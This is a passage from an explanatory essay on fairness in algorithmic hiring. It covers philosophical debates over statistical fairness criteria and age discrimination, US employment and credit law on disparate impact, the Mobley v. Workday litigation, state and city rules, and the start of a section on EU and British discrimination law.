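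An accurate prediction can also compound an earlier injustice. Suppose a worker's past employers stopped sending her on training courses when she turned 50. Her skills are now out of date, and a screen that rejects her for that reason adds to the earlier wrong. Hellman argues that decision-makers have a moral reason not to compound injustice, though other reasons can outweigh it. One objection is that the new employer did not cause the injustice and usually can't tell from a CV which weaknesses it produced. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues instead that employers have reason to avoid adding to the harm of living in a society where advantage follows group lines. This argument doesn't require tracing anyone's history.

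*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a different objection, that the idea of compounding injustice cannot fully explain why the two algorithms it compares seem morally different. Both track crime patterns, burden demographic groups unevenly and operate against a background of structural injustice.

Finally, a group may lose opportunities in many parts of life at once, which is why race and gender are protected but left-handedness is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Kathleen Creel and Hellman apply a similar idea to algorithms. If several borrowers called Jamila defaulted by chance in a lender's training data, the lender's program may learn to reject Jamilas. Creel and Hellman think this is arbitrary but becomes a serious moral problem only when other lenders use the same program or data, so that a Jamila can't borrow anywhere. However, an employer who rejects a woman out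 of contempt wrongs her even if every other employer would hire her, so a theory based on exclusion alone would make the wrong depend too much on what other people do.

### Why age is harder

All of these reasons apply more easily to sex than to age. If employers always preferred people under 40, everyone who lived past 40 would benefit from the preference and then lose it, whereas a woman rejected for her sex never benefits from the preference for men. Norman Daniels built a theory of justice between age groups on this observation in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). A policy that consistently treats young and old differently can treat people equally over their whole lives.

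Children also don't inherit their parents' age, so age-based disadvantage doesn't persist across generations in the way racial disadvantage does. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that children usually belong to the same racial group as their parents, so those whose parents were disadvantaged start life with less.

Daniels's argument works only if each person receives the advantage when young as well as the disadvantage when old. A woman who raised children until she was 42, or an immigrant who arrived at 45, never had the early advantage. Someone who loses a job at 57 and never finds another may spend decades in poverty, and an easier job search at 25 does little to make up for that. Employers' practices also change between generations. A person who is 60 in 2026 was 30 in 1996. If her employers promoted by seniority then and employers screen for youth now, her age has counted against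 her both times.

Treating age groups unequally may be objectionable even if each person's gains and losses balance out over a lifetime. In *Equality and Time* (1989), Dennis McKerlie considered a society whose members later change places, so that their lives as wholes are equal but at any moment some live far worse than others. He thought that egalitarians should care about this inequality. Juliana Bidadanure similarly holds, in *Justice Across Ages* (2021), that people of different ages should be able to relate to one another as equals at any given time, which rules out marginalising the old even if everyone takes a turn at being old.

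The whole-life argument is convincing for stable rules that impose small burdens, such as cheap rail fares for students. It is much weaker for hiring, where a rejection late in a career can be permanent and the rules rarely last for a working lifetime. The choice of view also affects what to measure. A confusion table covers one round of applicants, so comparing its two columns assumes that equality at a given time matters. Someone who cared only about whole lives would need to follow the same people for decades.

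### From reasons to definitions

The principle that like cases should be treated alike doesn't favour any one definition, because it leaves open which similarities count. It supports equalized odds if two applicants are alike when both would do the job well, and calibration if they are alike when both have the same score. More specific moral reasons favour particular definitions. If the complaint is that age is irrelevant among people who can do the job, equal opportunity is the direct test. Concerns about compounding injustice and exclusion from many parts of life favour demographic parity, since they are reasons to care who gets the jobs even when the records are accurate. They also lend some support to counterfactual fairness, which discounts the effects of a person's age or sex. Counting passes and rejections cannot establish whether a screen demeans anyone. The nearest formal rule for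 that concern is unawareness, which excludes only open use of the attribute.

The demand for individual treatment seems to support Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness, which needs a measure of how similar two applicants are. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, finds that this need can lead to a regress. If a second algorithm supplies the measure by learning which traits predict performance, someone has to check that this algorithm is fair too, and applying the same definition to it would require a third algorithm.

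### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven criteria and argues that ten of them are not requirements of fairness. He describes an algorithm that is plainly fair and shows that it violates those ten.

Each person in his example receives a random coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room, and no other algorithm could predict better.

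Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
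| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The two rooms have the same base rate, so unequal base rates, the usual explanation, can't account for the conflict between criteria here. The error rates differ because room A contains clearer cases: a coin labelled 0.125 is easier to call than one labelled 0.4. Only calibration within groups is satisfied, because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. Hedden also argues for calibration directly. If a score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, relying on it would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group.

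Hedden acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence anyone's coin, whereas race and gender affect the features that an algorithm uses. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. That is logically correct, but a criterion that fairness does not require in every conceivable case may still be required in hiring. *People are not coins*, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, makes this point, accepting that the criteria are not necessary for all systems but arguing that they may be for some of those most widely used today.

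Calibrated scores can also depend entirely on group membership. In a variation on his example, Hedden removes the labels and supposes that all coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B a 30% chance. Calibration within groups then requires scoring people by their room. He is inclined to accept this and give up the requirement that the algorithm ignore group membership. If the employer knew only its applicants' ages, calibrated scores would be 0.5 for everyone under 40 and 0.3 for everyone else, and a threshold of 0.4 would pass every younger applicant and no older one. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but would exclude 300 suitable older people, so calibration cannot be sufficient for fairness, as Hedden himself says.

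### Hu's reply and Eva's alternative

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes Hedden's positive argument. Defenders of calibration say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. But each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. This is what philosophers of probability call the reference class problem, in which one person can have several probabilities, depending on which group an observer places them in.

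Hu imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but this doesn't determine which probability Emily's score stands for.

The employer's scores could have the same problem. Of the 320 older applicants who score 0.6, 192 are suitable, which is 60%, as calibration requires. Suppose 240 of the 320 are aged 40 to 54, of whom 156 are suitable, and the other 80 are 55 or over, of whom 36 are suitable. Then 65% of the applicants who score 0.6 are suitable in the first age band, but only 45% in the second. Calibrating within narrower bands would help, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. And if the employer knew the right group for each applicant,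 it could look up that group's rate and would not need the assurance that calibration offers.

Hu argues that stylised examples hide the difficulty, because when people have no characteristics besides the room they are in, the question of which group to use does not arise. Hu's reply undermines the claim that calibration protects individuals, but Hu accepts that it does not show calibration to be worthless. An employer could still use calibration to check whether the screen misjudges older applicants on average. Calibration is then one group statistic among others, without the special status that Hedden gives it.

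Eva thinks that work on group fairness should focus on socially important groups. He has proposed a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Calibrated scores, such as the employer's, always meet this criterion, but uncalibrated scores can meet it too. Hu discusses Eva's example of an algorithm, similar to an insurer's, that overrates older drivers relative to younger ones at one risk score and underrates them at another. Eva judges the algorithm fair because the errors offset each other. Hu answers that this is little consolation to an older driver with good credit who is disadvantaged by the errors.

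Eva's criterion forbids differences in scores between groups that are larger than the differences in their base rates. It also forbids smaller differences, on the ground that treating a safer group as equally risky is unfair to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that such treatment may not always be unfair. Airports scan everyone's bags although passengers do not pose equal risks, and most people see that as fair.

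Eva also notes that Stewart and colleagues proved that base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. Replacing calibration with base rate tracking therefore doesn't avoid the conflict between criteria.

### Equal concern and unequal accuracy

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) objects to the focus on what scores mean, because equal predictive accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, while questions of fairness usually concern what to do. Hedden can answer that he was assessing only predictions, and that a fair prediction may lead to an unfair decision, but an employer has to make both the prediction and the decision.

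*Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) argues that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group compared with another. The thresholds it uses for each group reflect how much it cares. If the employer used a threshold of 0.5 for younger applicants but 0.8 for those over 40, it would be treating a bad hire as four times as bad as missing a good one, but only for the older applicants. They would have good reason to resent that.

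Thresholds are often secret, so Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal concern. This evidence can mislead. The employer's screen applies the same threshold to everyone, but its ratio is higher for older applicants because scores are distributed differently in the two groups. That higher ratio could be mistaken for greater eagerness to avoid rejecting suitable older people. Hellman also defends the ratio as a measure, but treats a disparity as only a sign of possible unfairness because base rates affect it too.

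Equal concern for everyone can justify different thresholds for different groups. Robert Long argues that when a mistake harms one group more than another, the threshold should reflect this. If a rejected 58-year-old typically takes twice as long as a 30-year-old to find other work, counting both applicants' losses equally would favour a lower threshold for the 58-year-old.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, apply a moral standard to the predictions themselves. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They argue that measurement and research tend to treat the better-off as the normal case and so work less well for everyone else, and that endorsing a model that fails this standard helps to sustain the disadvantage.

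This principle applies to a fault that doesn't show in the employer's table. If managers underrated 100 older workers who did well, the screen's real accuracy for the older group is 74%, not 80%. Fairer ratings could improve the screen for older applicants without making it worse for younger ones, so the employer has no excuse for the gap. Lazar and Stone find no injustice in Hedden's example, however, because chance explains why one room's coins are harder to predict, neither room suffers from a history of injustice, and nothing depends on the result. They think his example removes the features that make unequal performance unjust. Their principle doesn't specify which groups count or how large a loss is disproportionate, and both questions are hard to answer for age. For example, the group of workers over 40 includes both a 45-year-old manager and a 62-year-old cleaner, who hardly share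 a disadvantage.

### Green's argument for looking beyond the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the debate over criteria starts too late. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness, because it examines a single decision and takes the surrounding conditions as given. A perfectly accurate risk assessment would satisfy both ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's, but it would still recommend jailing a larger share of Black defendants before trial, because past and present discrimination has left them at higher risk of reoffending.

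Green thinks the conflict between criteria becomes a serious dilemma when whatever counts against people in the decision is more common in an oppressed group, and the decision then makes those people worse off. His substantive approach addresses both conditions. Governments can reduce the disparity through education, welfare and housing, and they can make a high-risk label less harmful by responding with support instead of detention. Green cites jurisdictions that stopped detaining people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and observed no rise in reoffending. In hiring, the equivalents would be training for older workers and unemployment support that makes rejection less harmful.

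Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) also start from structural injustice but criticise the procedure. They argue that algorithms used on their own are too crude to identify which cases are relevantly similar under such conditions, so relying on them alone is unjust whatever the outcome.

Green's proposals would make the choice of criterion matter less, but decision-makers would still have to choose one. He grants that the mathematical incompatibility remains for anyone making decisions about individuals in an unequal society, and that his approach doesn't lay out precise steps. An employer with 2,000 applications still has to set a threshold this month. Some differences between age groups may also come from ageing itself, and reforming training or promotion would not remove those.

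Lazar and Stone also object on political grounds to telling engineers to build just societies instead of just algorithms, because engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Green would answer that he wants communities and reform movements to lead, with algorithms in a supporting role at most. The two positions are largely compatible, since an engineer can be responsible for a screen's avoidable errors while legislators and employers are responsible for how much a rejection harms the person rejected.

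### When a correlate becomes an objectionable proxy

Any reason an employer has for not using age is also a reason to worry about features that stand in for it. But almost everything on a CV, including experience, correlates with age to some degree, so correlation alone can't make a feature objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares several accounts of what does.

If a proxy is a feature that closely matches the protected group, someone must decide how close the match must be, and in which direction. Nearly all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women did not attend one. A program that gives these graduates lower scores therefore harms almost only women, yet does not affect most women.

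Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz instead count a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. By this test, graduation year is probably a proxy for age, because it is unlikely to predict performance among applicants of the same age. Knowledge of current software is not a proxy if it does predict performance among people of the same age. The test is awkward for lending, because a borrower's postcode predicts repayment partly through wealth and so would not count as a proxy for race, even where segregation determined who lives there.

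Hellman's account covers that case, since she treats a feature as a proxy if past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does. Other writers define a proxy by intention. On their view, an employer who chose graduation year to keep out older people would be using a proxy, however weak the correlation with age. This definition covers deliberate evasion, but not a network that learns to exclude older people by graduation year without anyone intending it.

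Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Hu go further and question whether the attribute can be separated from its correlates at all. If part of being a man in a society is that others steer you towards mathematics, a program that rewards mathematics degrees is responding to sex. Naftali Weinberger disagrees and argues that analysts can still isolate the effect of the signals by which others recognise someone's sex or race.

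These accounts rest on different views of what is wrong with discrimination, and an employer can accept more than one. The features easiest to give up are those that the test of added information shows have no independent use. History matters most for features that do have one. A long spell of unemployment may predict performance at any age, but if earlier employers rejected an applicant because she was 56, counting the gap against her adds to the harm their discrimination caused.

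## What United States law requires

American courts dealt with proxies for age, sex and race long before employers used neural networks, mostly in cases about written tests, pensions and layoffs. The two main federal statutes on hiring are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), which covers people aged 40 or over. Under either statute, an employer can be liable for intentional discrimination or for the discriminatory effects of a rule that looks neutral.

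### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means deciding about someone because of a protected attribute. Showing that the attribute predicts the outcome is generally no defence. The Los Angeles water department used to make female employees pay more into its pension fund than men, because women on average live longer and collect more. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this violated Title VII. Nobody disputed the averages, but the statute protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. This rule is stricter than Schauer's defence of accurate generalisation would support. An employer whose network used applicants' ages to lower their scores would risk the same kind of claim under the ADEA.

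In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer that acts on years of service does not necessarily discriminate by age, because the two are distinct even though they are correlated. The company had fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension rights were due to vest. The Court left open that an employer could still discriminate by age if it used such a feature because it assumed that the people it picked out were old. This exception fits poorly when a network learns to mark down early graduation years without anyone intending it.

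Disparate impact liability doesn't require intent to discriminate. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing marks on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court found the requirements unlawful regardless of the company's motives, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

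### The order of proof

According to a summary by the law firm Hinckley Allen, a Title VII disparate impact case has up to three stages. Applicants must first show that a particular practice produces a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact.

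Suppose the two groups in the running example were men and women, with selection rates of 50% and 38%. The women could rely on the 12-point gap even though the screen satisfies equalized odds, because the first stage of the case compares selection rates, as demographic parity does. But the gap only obliges the employer to justify the screen. The employer would cite its records, in which suitable people pass four times as often as unsuitable ones. The women might reply that the managers' ratings used in those records undervalue women's work, or that a network trained on better ratings would predict equally well with a smaller gap. The search for alternatives may matter more for software than it did for Duke Power, because an engineer can train and compare a hundred versions of a network, which was never practical with printed tests.

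Age cases are easier for employers to win, because the ADEA permits decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the city had given proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, to match what nearby forces paid. Older officers tended to have served longer, so they generally got proportionally smaller raises. The Supreme Court confirmed that the ADEA allows disparate impact claims but rejected this one, because matching nearby forces' pay was a reasonable aim. The city did not have to prove that no better method existed.

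The employer still has to prove that its factor was reasonable, as the Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). The case resembles automated screening because managers scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, added points for years of service, and used the totals to choose whom to lay off. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old.

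### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparities in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. ASE, an employers' association, describes these guidelines, which date from 1978, as the longstanding framework for assessing adverse impact and validating tests. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The running example gives

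38% / 50% = 0.76,

which is below 0.80. The employer would have to pass 400 of the 1,000 older applicants, 20 more than it does now, to reach the line.

The guidelines define adverse impact only for race, sex and ethnic groups, so applying the ratio to age goes beyond them. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If 25 of 50 younger applicants and 19 of 50 older ones pass, the ratio is still 0.76, but a gap that large would arise by chance roughly three times in ten. If 500 of 1,000 younger applicants and 410 of 1,000 older ones pass, the ratio is an acceptable 0.82, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

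The four-fifths rule can miss a large disparity when selection rates are high. A screen that passes 98% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.82, above the rule's 0.80 threshold, yet it rejects people in the second group ten times as often. The rule is therefore a way of deciding which practices to examine. An employer whose ratio is below 0.80 may be able to justify the practice, and one whose ratio is above it may still be liable.

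The result also depends on the age bands. In the variation where half of the applicants aged 40 to 54 pass but only a fifth of those aged 55 or over do, the older band's pass rate is 0.40 times that of the under-40s. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether workers in their fifties can base an ADEA impact claim on a comparison within the protected group. The Third Circuit allowed it in 2017, after the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had rejected it.

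### Different rules for credit

Lenders may use age in ways that employers may not. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit discrimination on grounds including race, sex and age, but it allows lenders to use age in a scoring system that is derived from data and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The system may not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value, and the regulations define elderly as 62 or over.

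A value counts as negative if it is less favourable than the lender's experience warrants or than the value for the most favoured younger age group. If a sound scoring system gives 20 points to borrowers in their twenties and 35 to those in their fifties, a 65-year-old must receive at least 35 for age. A 25-year-old cannot challenge the lower age value under this provision. The law has no matching exception for sex, so the lender could not award points for being a woman or a man, however well sex predicted repayment.

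### Different cut-offs for different groups

Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that finds a disparity therefore may not lower the threshold on such a test for the disadvantaged group so that more of its members pass. Congress was responding to the practice of grading candidates against others of their own race. The clause does not define "test", so an employer would be taking a risk if it assumed that a network's score for a CV was not covered.

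The clause does not name age, and the ADEA has no equivalent. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) that the ADEA does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. Federal law would therefore probably let the employer in the running example use a lower threshold for applicants over 40, but not for women. Some state laws, such as New Jersey's, also protect younger adults, so the same policy could be unlawful in those states.

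Employers also take a legal risk when they discard test results. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after almost all those who scored high enough were white and none were Black, saying it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates because it lacked "a strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a suit. The Court did not object to considering the effects on different groups while designing a test. An employer therefore faces less legal risk if it looks for disparities before it uses a screen than if it overturns the results once people have them.

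### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law since 2025. President Trump ordered the change in Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability as far as possible and directs every agency to give enforcement low priority.

Trump argues in the order that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. He says disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' results differ, and that employers therefore avoid useful tests or balance their workforces by race to protect themselves from lawsuits. He concludes that the doctrine requires discrimination that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids.

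The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, disputes each step of this argument in its reply, *Trump's Executive Order*. It argues that claimants must show a significant disparity, that employers acting in good faith usually have little trouble showing a practice is necessary, and that proving a better alternative exists can be complicated and expensive. Title VII itself bans quotas. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, Justice Kennedy wrote that limits of this kind avoid serious constitutional questions.

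The critics are right that the order of proof is far from an insurmountable presumption. The government's worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, since New Haven did discard an exam because of its racial results. The Supreme Court has also never squarely resolved the constitutional question that Justice Scalia raised in *Ricci*. That question has much less bearing on the ADEA, because the Constitution gives age far weaker protection than race, as the Massachusetts police case showed. Even so, the executive order covers all disparate-impact liability, and it directs the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose such liability for "race, sex, or age".

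The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that investigates job discrimination, withdrew its guidance on hiring algorithms in January 2025. On September 15 it told its field offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth. Charges that also alleged other kinds of discrimination could continue, according to *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025), by the law firm Venable. The EEOC has also cut many of the statisticians and labour economists who would work on disparate-impact cases.

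Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, challenged the closures in court. She had complained to the EEOC that Amazon's delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this burdened women more than men. The agency was investigating until the memo ended the inquiry. A federal judge dismissed her suit in November 2025 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). He ruled that she lacked standing to contest the agency's choice of cases and suggested that she could sue Amazon directly. He did not decide whether the closures were lawful.

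In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the disparate impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the statute on discrimination by recipients of federal money. Only the government could enforce those provisions, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private people cannot sue under them. Job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves under Title VII, after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving a notice of their right to sue.

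In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. The acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said in the department's announcement that the opinion would "allow businesses to hire based on performance". Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). One risk is that an employer relying on the opinion would still face private suits. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines but had not done so by July. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that rescission would remove the protection employers get from validating a test under the guidelines but leave the statutory claim in place.

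The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change for credit. On April 22, 2026, it published a rule, effective July 21, that removed the "effects test" from the credit regulation. Under that test, a lender could violate the regulation through a neutral practice that burdened one group more than others. In proposing the change, the Bureau argued that the credit statute contains no language about effects. Supporters of the test point to endorsements of it in congressional reports from the 1970s. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

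Borrowers can still ask a court to recognise impact claims under the statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, including the Bureau's new one. But the statute shields lenders that comply in good faith with the Bureau's rules, which may make such suits hard to win while the rule remains in force.

### Mobley v. Workday

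In the most closely watched private suit, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software disadvantages applicants by age, race and disability, partly because it learns from employers' existing workforces. Employers use Workday's platform to receive and sort job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none, and that he was often rejected within minutes. He named no employer as a defendant. Other applicants have since joined the suit and added claims of sex discrimination.

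Workday denies this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's stated qualifications with the job's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This claim of unawareness would help against an allegation of disparate treatment, but it does not answer an allegation of disparate impact, because the software could still disadvantage older people through proxies.

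### Can a software vendor be liable?

Title VII and the ADEA regulate employers, and Workday was not Mobley's employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed because the statutes also cover an employer's "agent". If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had handed part of their traditional hiring work to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. She reasoned that the vendor of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort people by age would not be liable, because the program only carries out the employer's instructions.

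Chang (2026) defends this theory in *Algorithm as Agent*. Under the common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, with the consent of both. Control is the difficult element because an employer cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary rules. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a recommendation or cancel the contract.

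Workday draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that its customers make the decisions because they control how they sort and reject applicants. Evidence of that control could help or hurt either side. It helps to establish that Workday is the employers' agent, but too much of it would suggest that Workday only supplies a tool, as the maker of a spreadsheet does. The outcome may depend on how much weight recruiters actually give to Workday's recommendations.

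### The age collective

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which people join only by opting in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application with a result other than a recommendation to hire, and Workday must have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" label could qualify someone for the collective, but the judge left the parties to work out the cutoff.

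Judge Lin held that the applicants all shared the question of how Workday's system affected people over 40. At this stage, they need only make a plausible case that they are in a similar position. She did not find that the software discriminates. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and warned that hundreds of millions of people might join. Judge Lin replied that the definition of the group would exclude many of them and that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people uninformed. To find applicants over 40, she suggested using graduation year or work experience as a proxy for age.

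### The 2026 rulings

Workday then argued that job applicants cannot bring impact claims under the ADEA. The relevant clause refers to an employer's "employees", whereas Title VII's equivalent also names applicants. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had accepted this argument, but their decisions do not bind a court in California. Judge Lin rejected it on March 6, 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She held that *Loper Bright* had not undermined an earlier ruling from her court allowing such claims, because that ruling did not depend on deference to the EEOC. She also found the agency's longstanding interpretation persuasive.

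In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately because she found that an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end. A later appeal could still defeat the age claim on this point alone. If the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, agreed with the other two circuits, rejected applicants across the western states could no longer bring impact claims under the ADEA.

In another ruling, on May 29, a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege covered them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. She also held that Workday could not be made to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. But she ordered Workday to disclose workforce reports about its own staff, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.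 The privilege ruling gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, which may keep the results from rejected applicants.

On June 22 Judge Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed, including those of applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues note that she also rejected the argument that Workday can be liable under that law only if its customers are also liable.

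### The dispute over group claims

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the case as a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings Workday made in response on November 10. In one, Workday opposes the proposed classes, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. In the other, it asks the judge to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

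Workday argues that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. If that is correct, they have yet to produce the comparison of selection rates that an age impact claim requires.

Workday also argues that the applicants describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as at nearly 500 that had not. This makes any one person's long run of rejections weaker evidence that the features discriminate. It does not show that the features are harmless, because most applicants for most jobs fail with or without software. If a feature cut older applicants' chances from 4% to 3%, nearly all of them would still have the same outcome to report. Detecting the effect would require comparing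 selection rates by age at employers with and without the feature.

These are the company's arguments, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software has an unlawful impact. The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. If Judge Lin dissolves the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, and few people can afford to analyse a vendor's software over one rejected application.

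### State and city rules

States can enforce disparate impact law even when federal agencies do not. California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and whether they tested for bias is relevant to a claim. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. It also requires employers to tell people when AI plays a part in employment decisions.

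Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, but then postponed it. As of March 2026, it was due to take effect at the end of June. The date and terms have been in dispute, so employers there need to confirm which version applies. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

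New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not have to cover age, so the employer in the running example could publish a compliant audit that omits its ratio of 0.76. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, though a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective.

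## What European Union and British law requires

European law also distinguishes between deciding by a protected attribute and applying a neutral rule that burdens one group. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that the second idea came from the American *Griggs* case. The EU sets common rules in directives, which each member state writes into its own law. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the resulting national laws are only partly harmonised. Britain put the same rules into the Equality Act 2010 and kept it after leaving the EU.

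### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying, without justification, an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The two resemble disparate treatment and disparate impact, but direct discrimination doesn't require hostility or even a conscious preference.

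In 1990 Britain's highest court applied this principle to a perfect proxy. Eastleigh council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, although both were 61. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the judges still found direct sex discrimination, because a rule based on pension age was in effect a rule based on sex.

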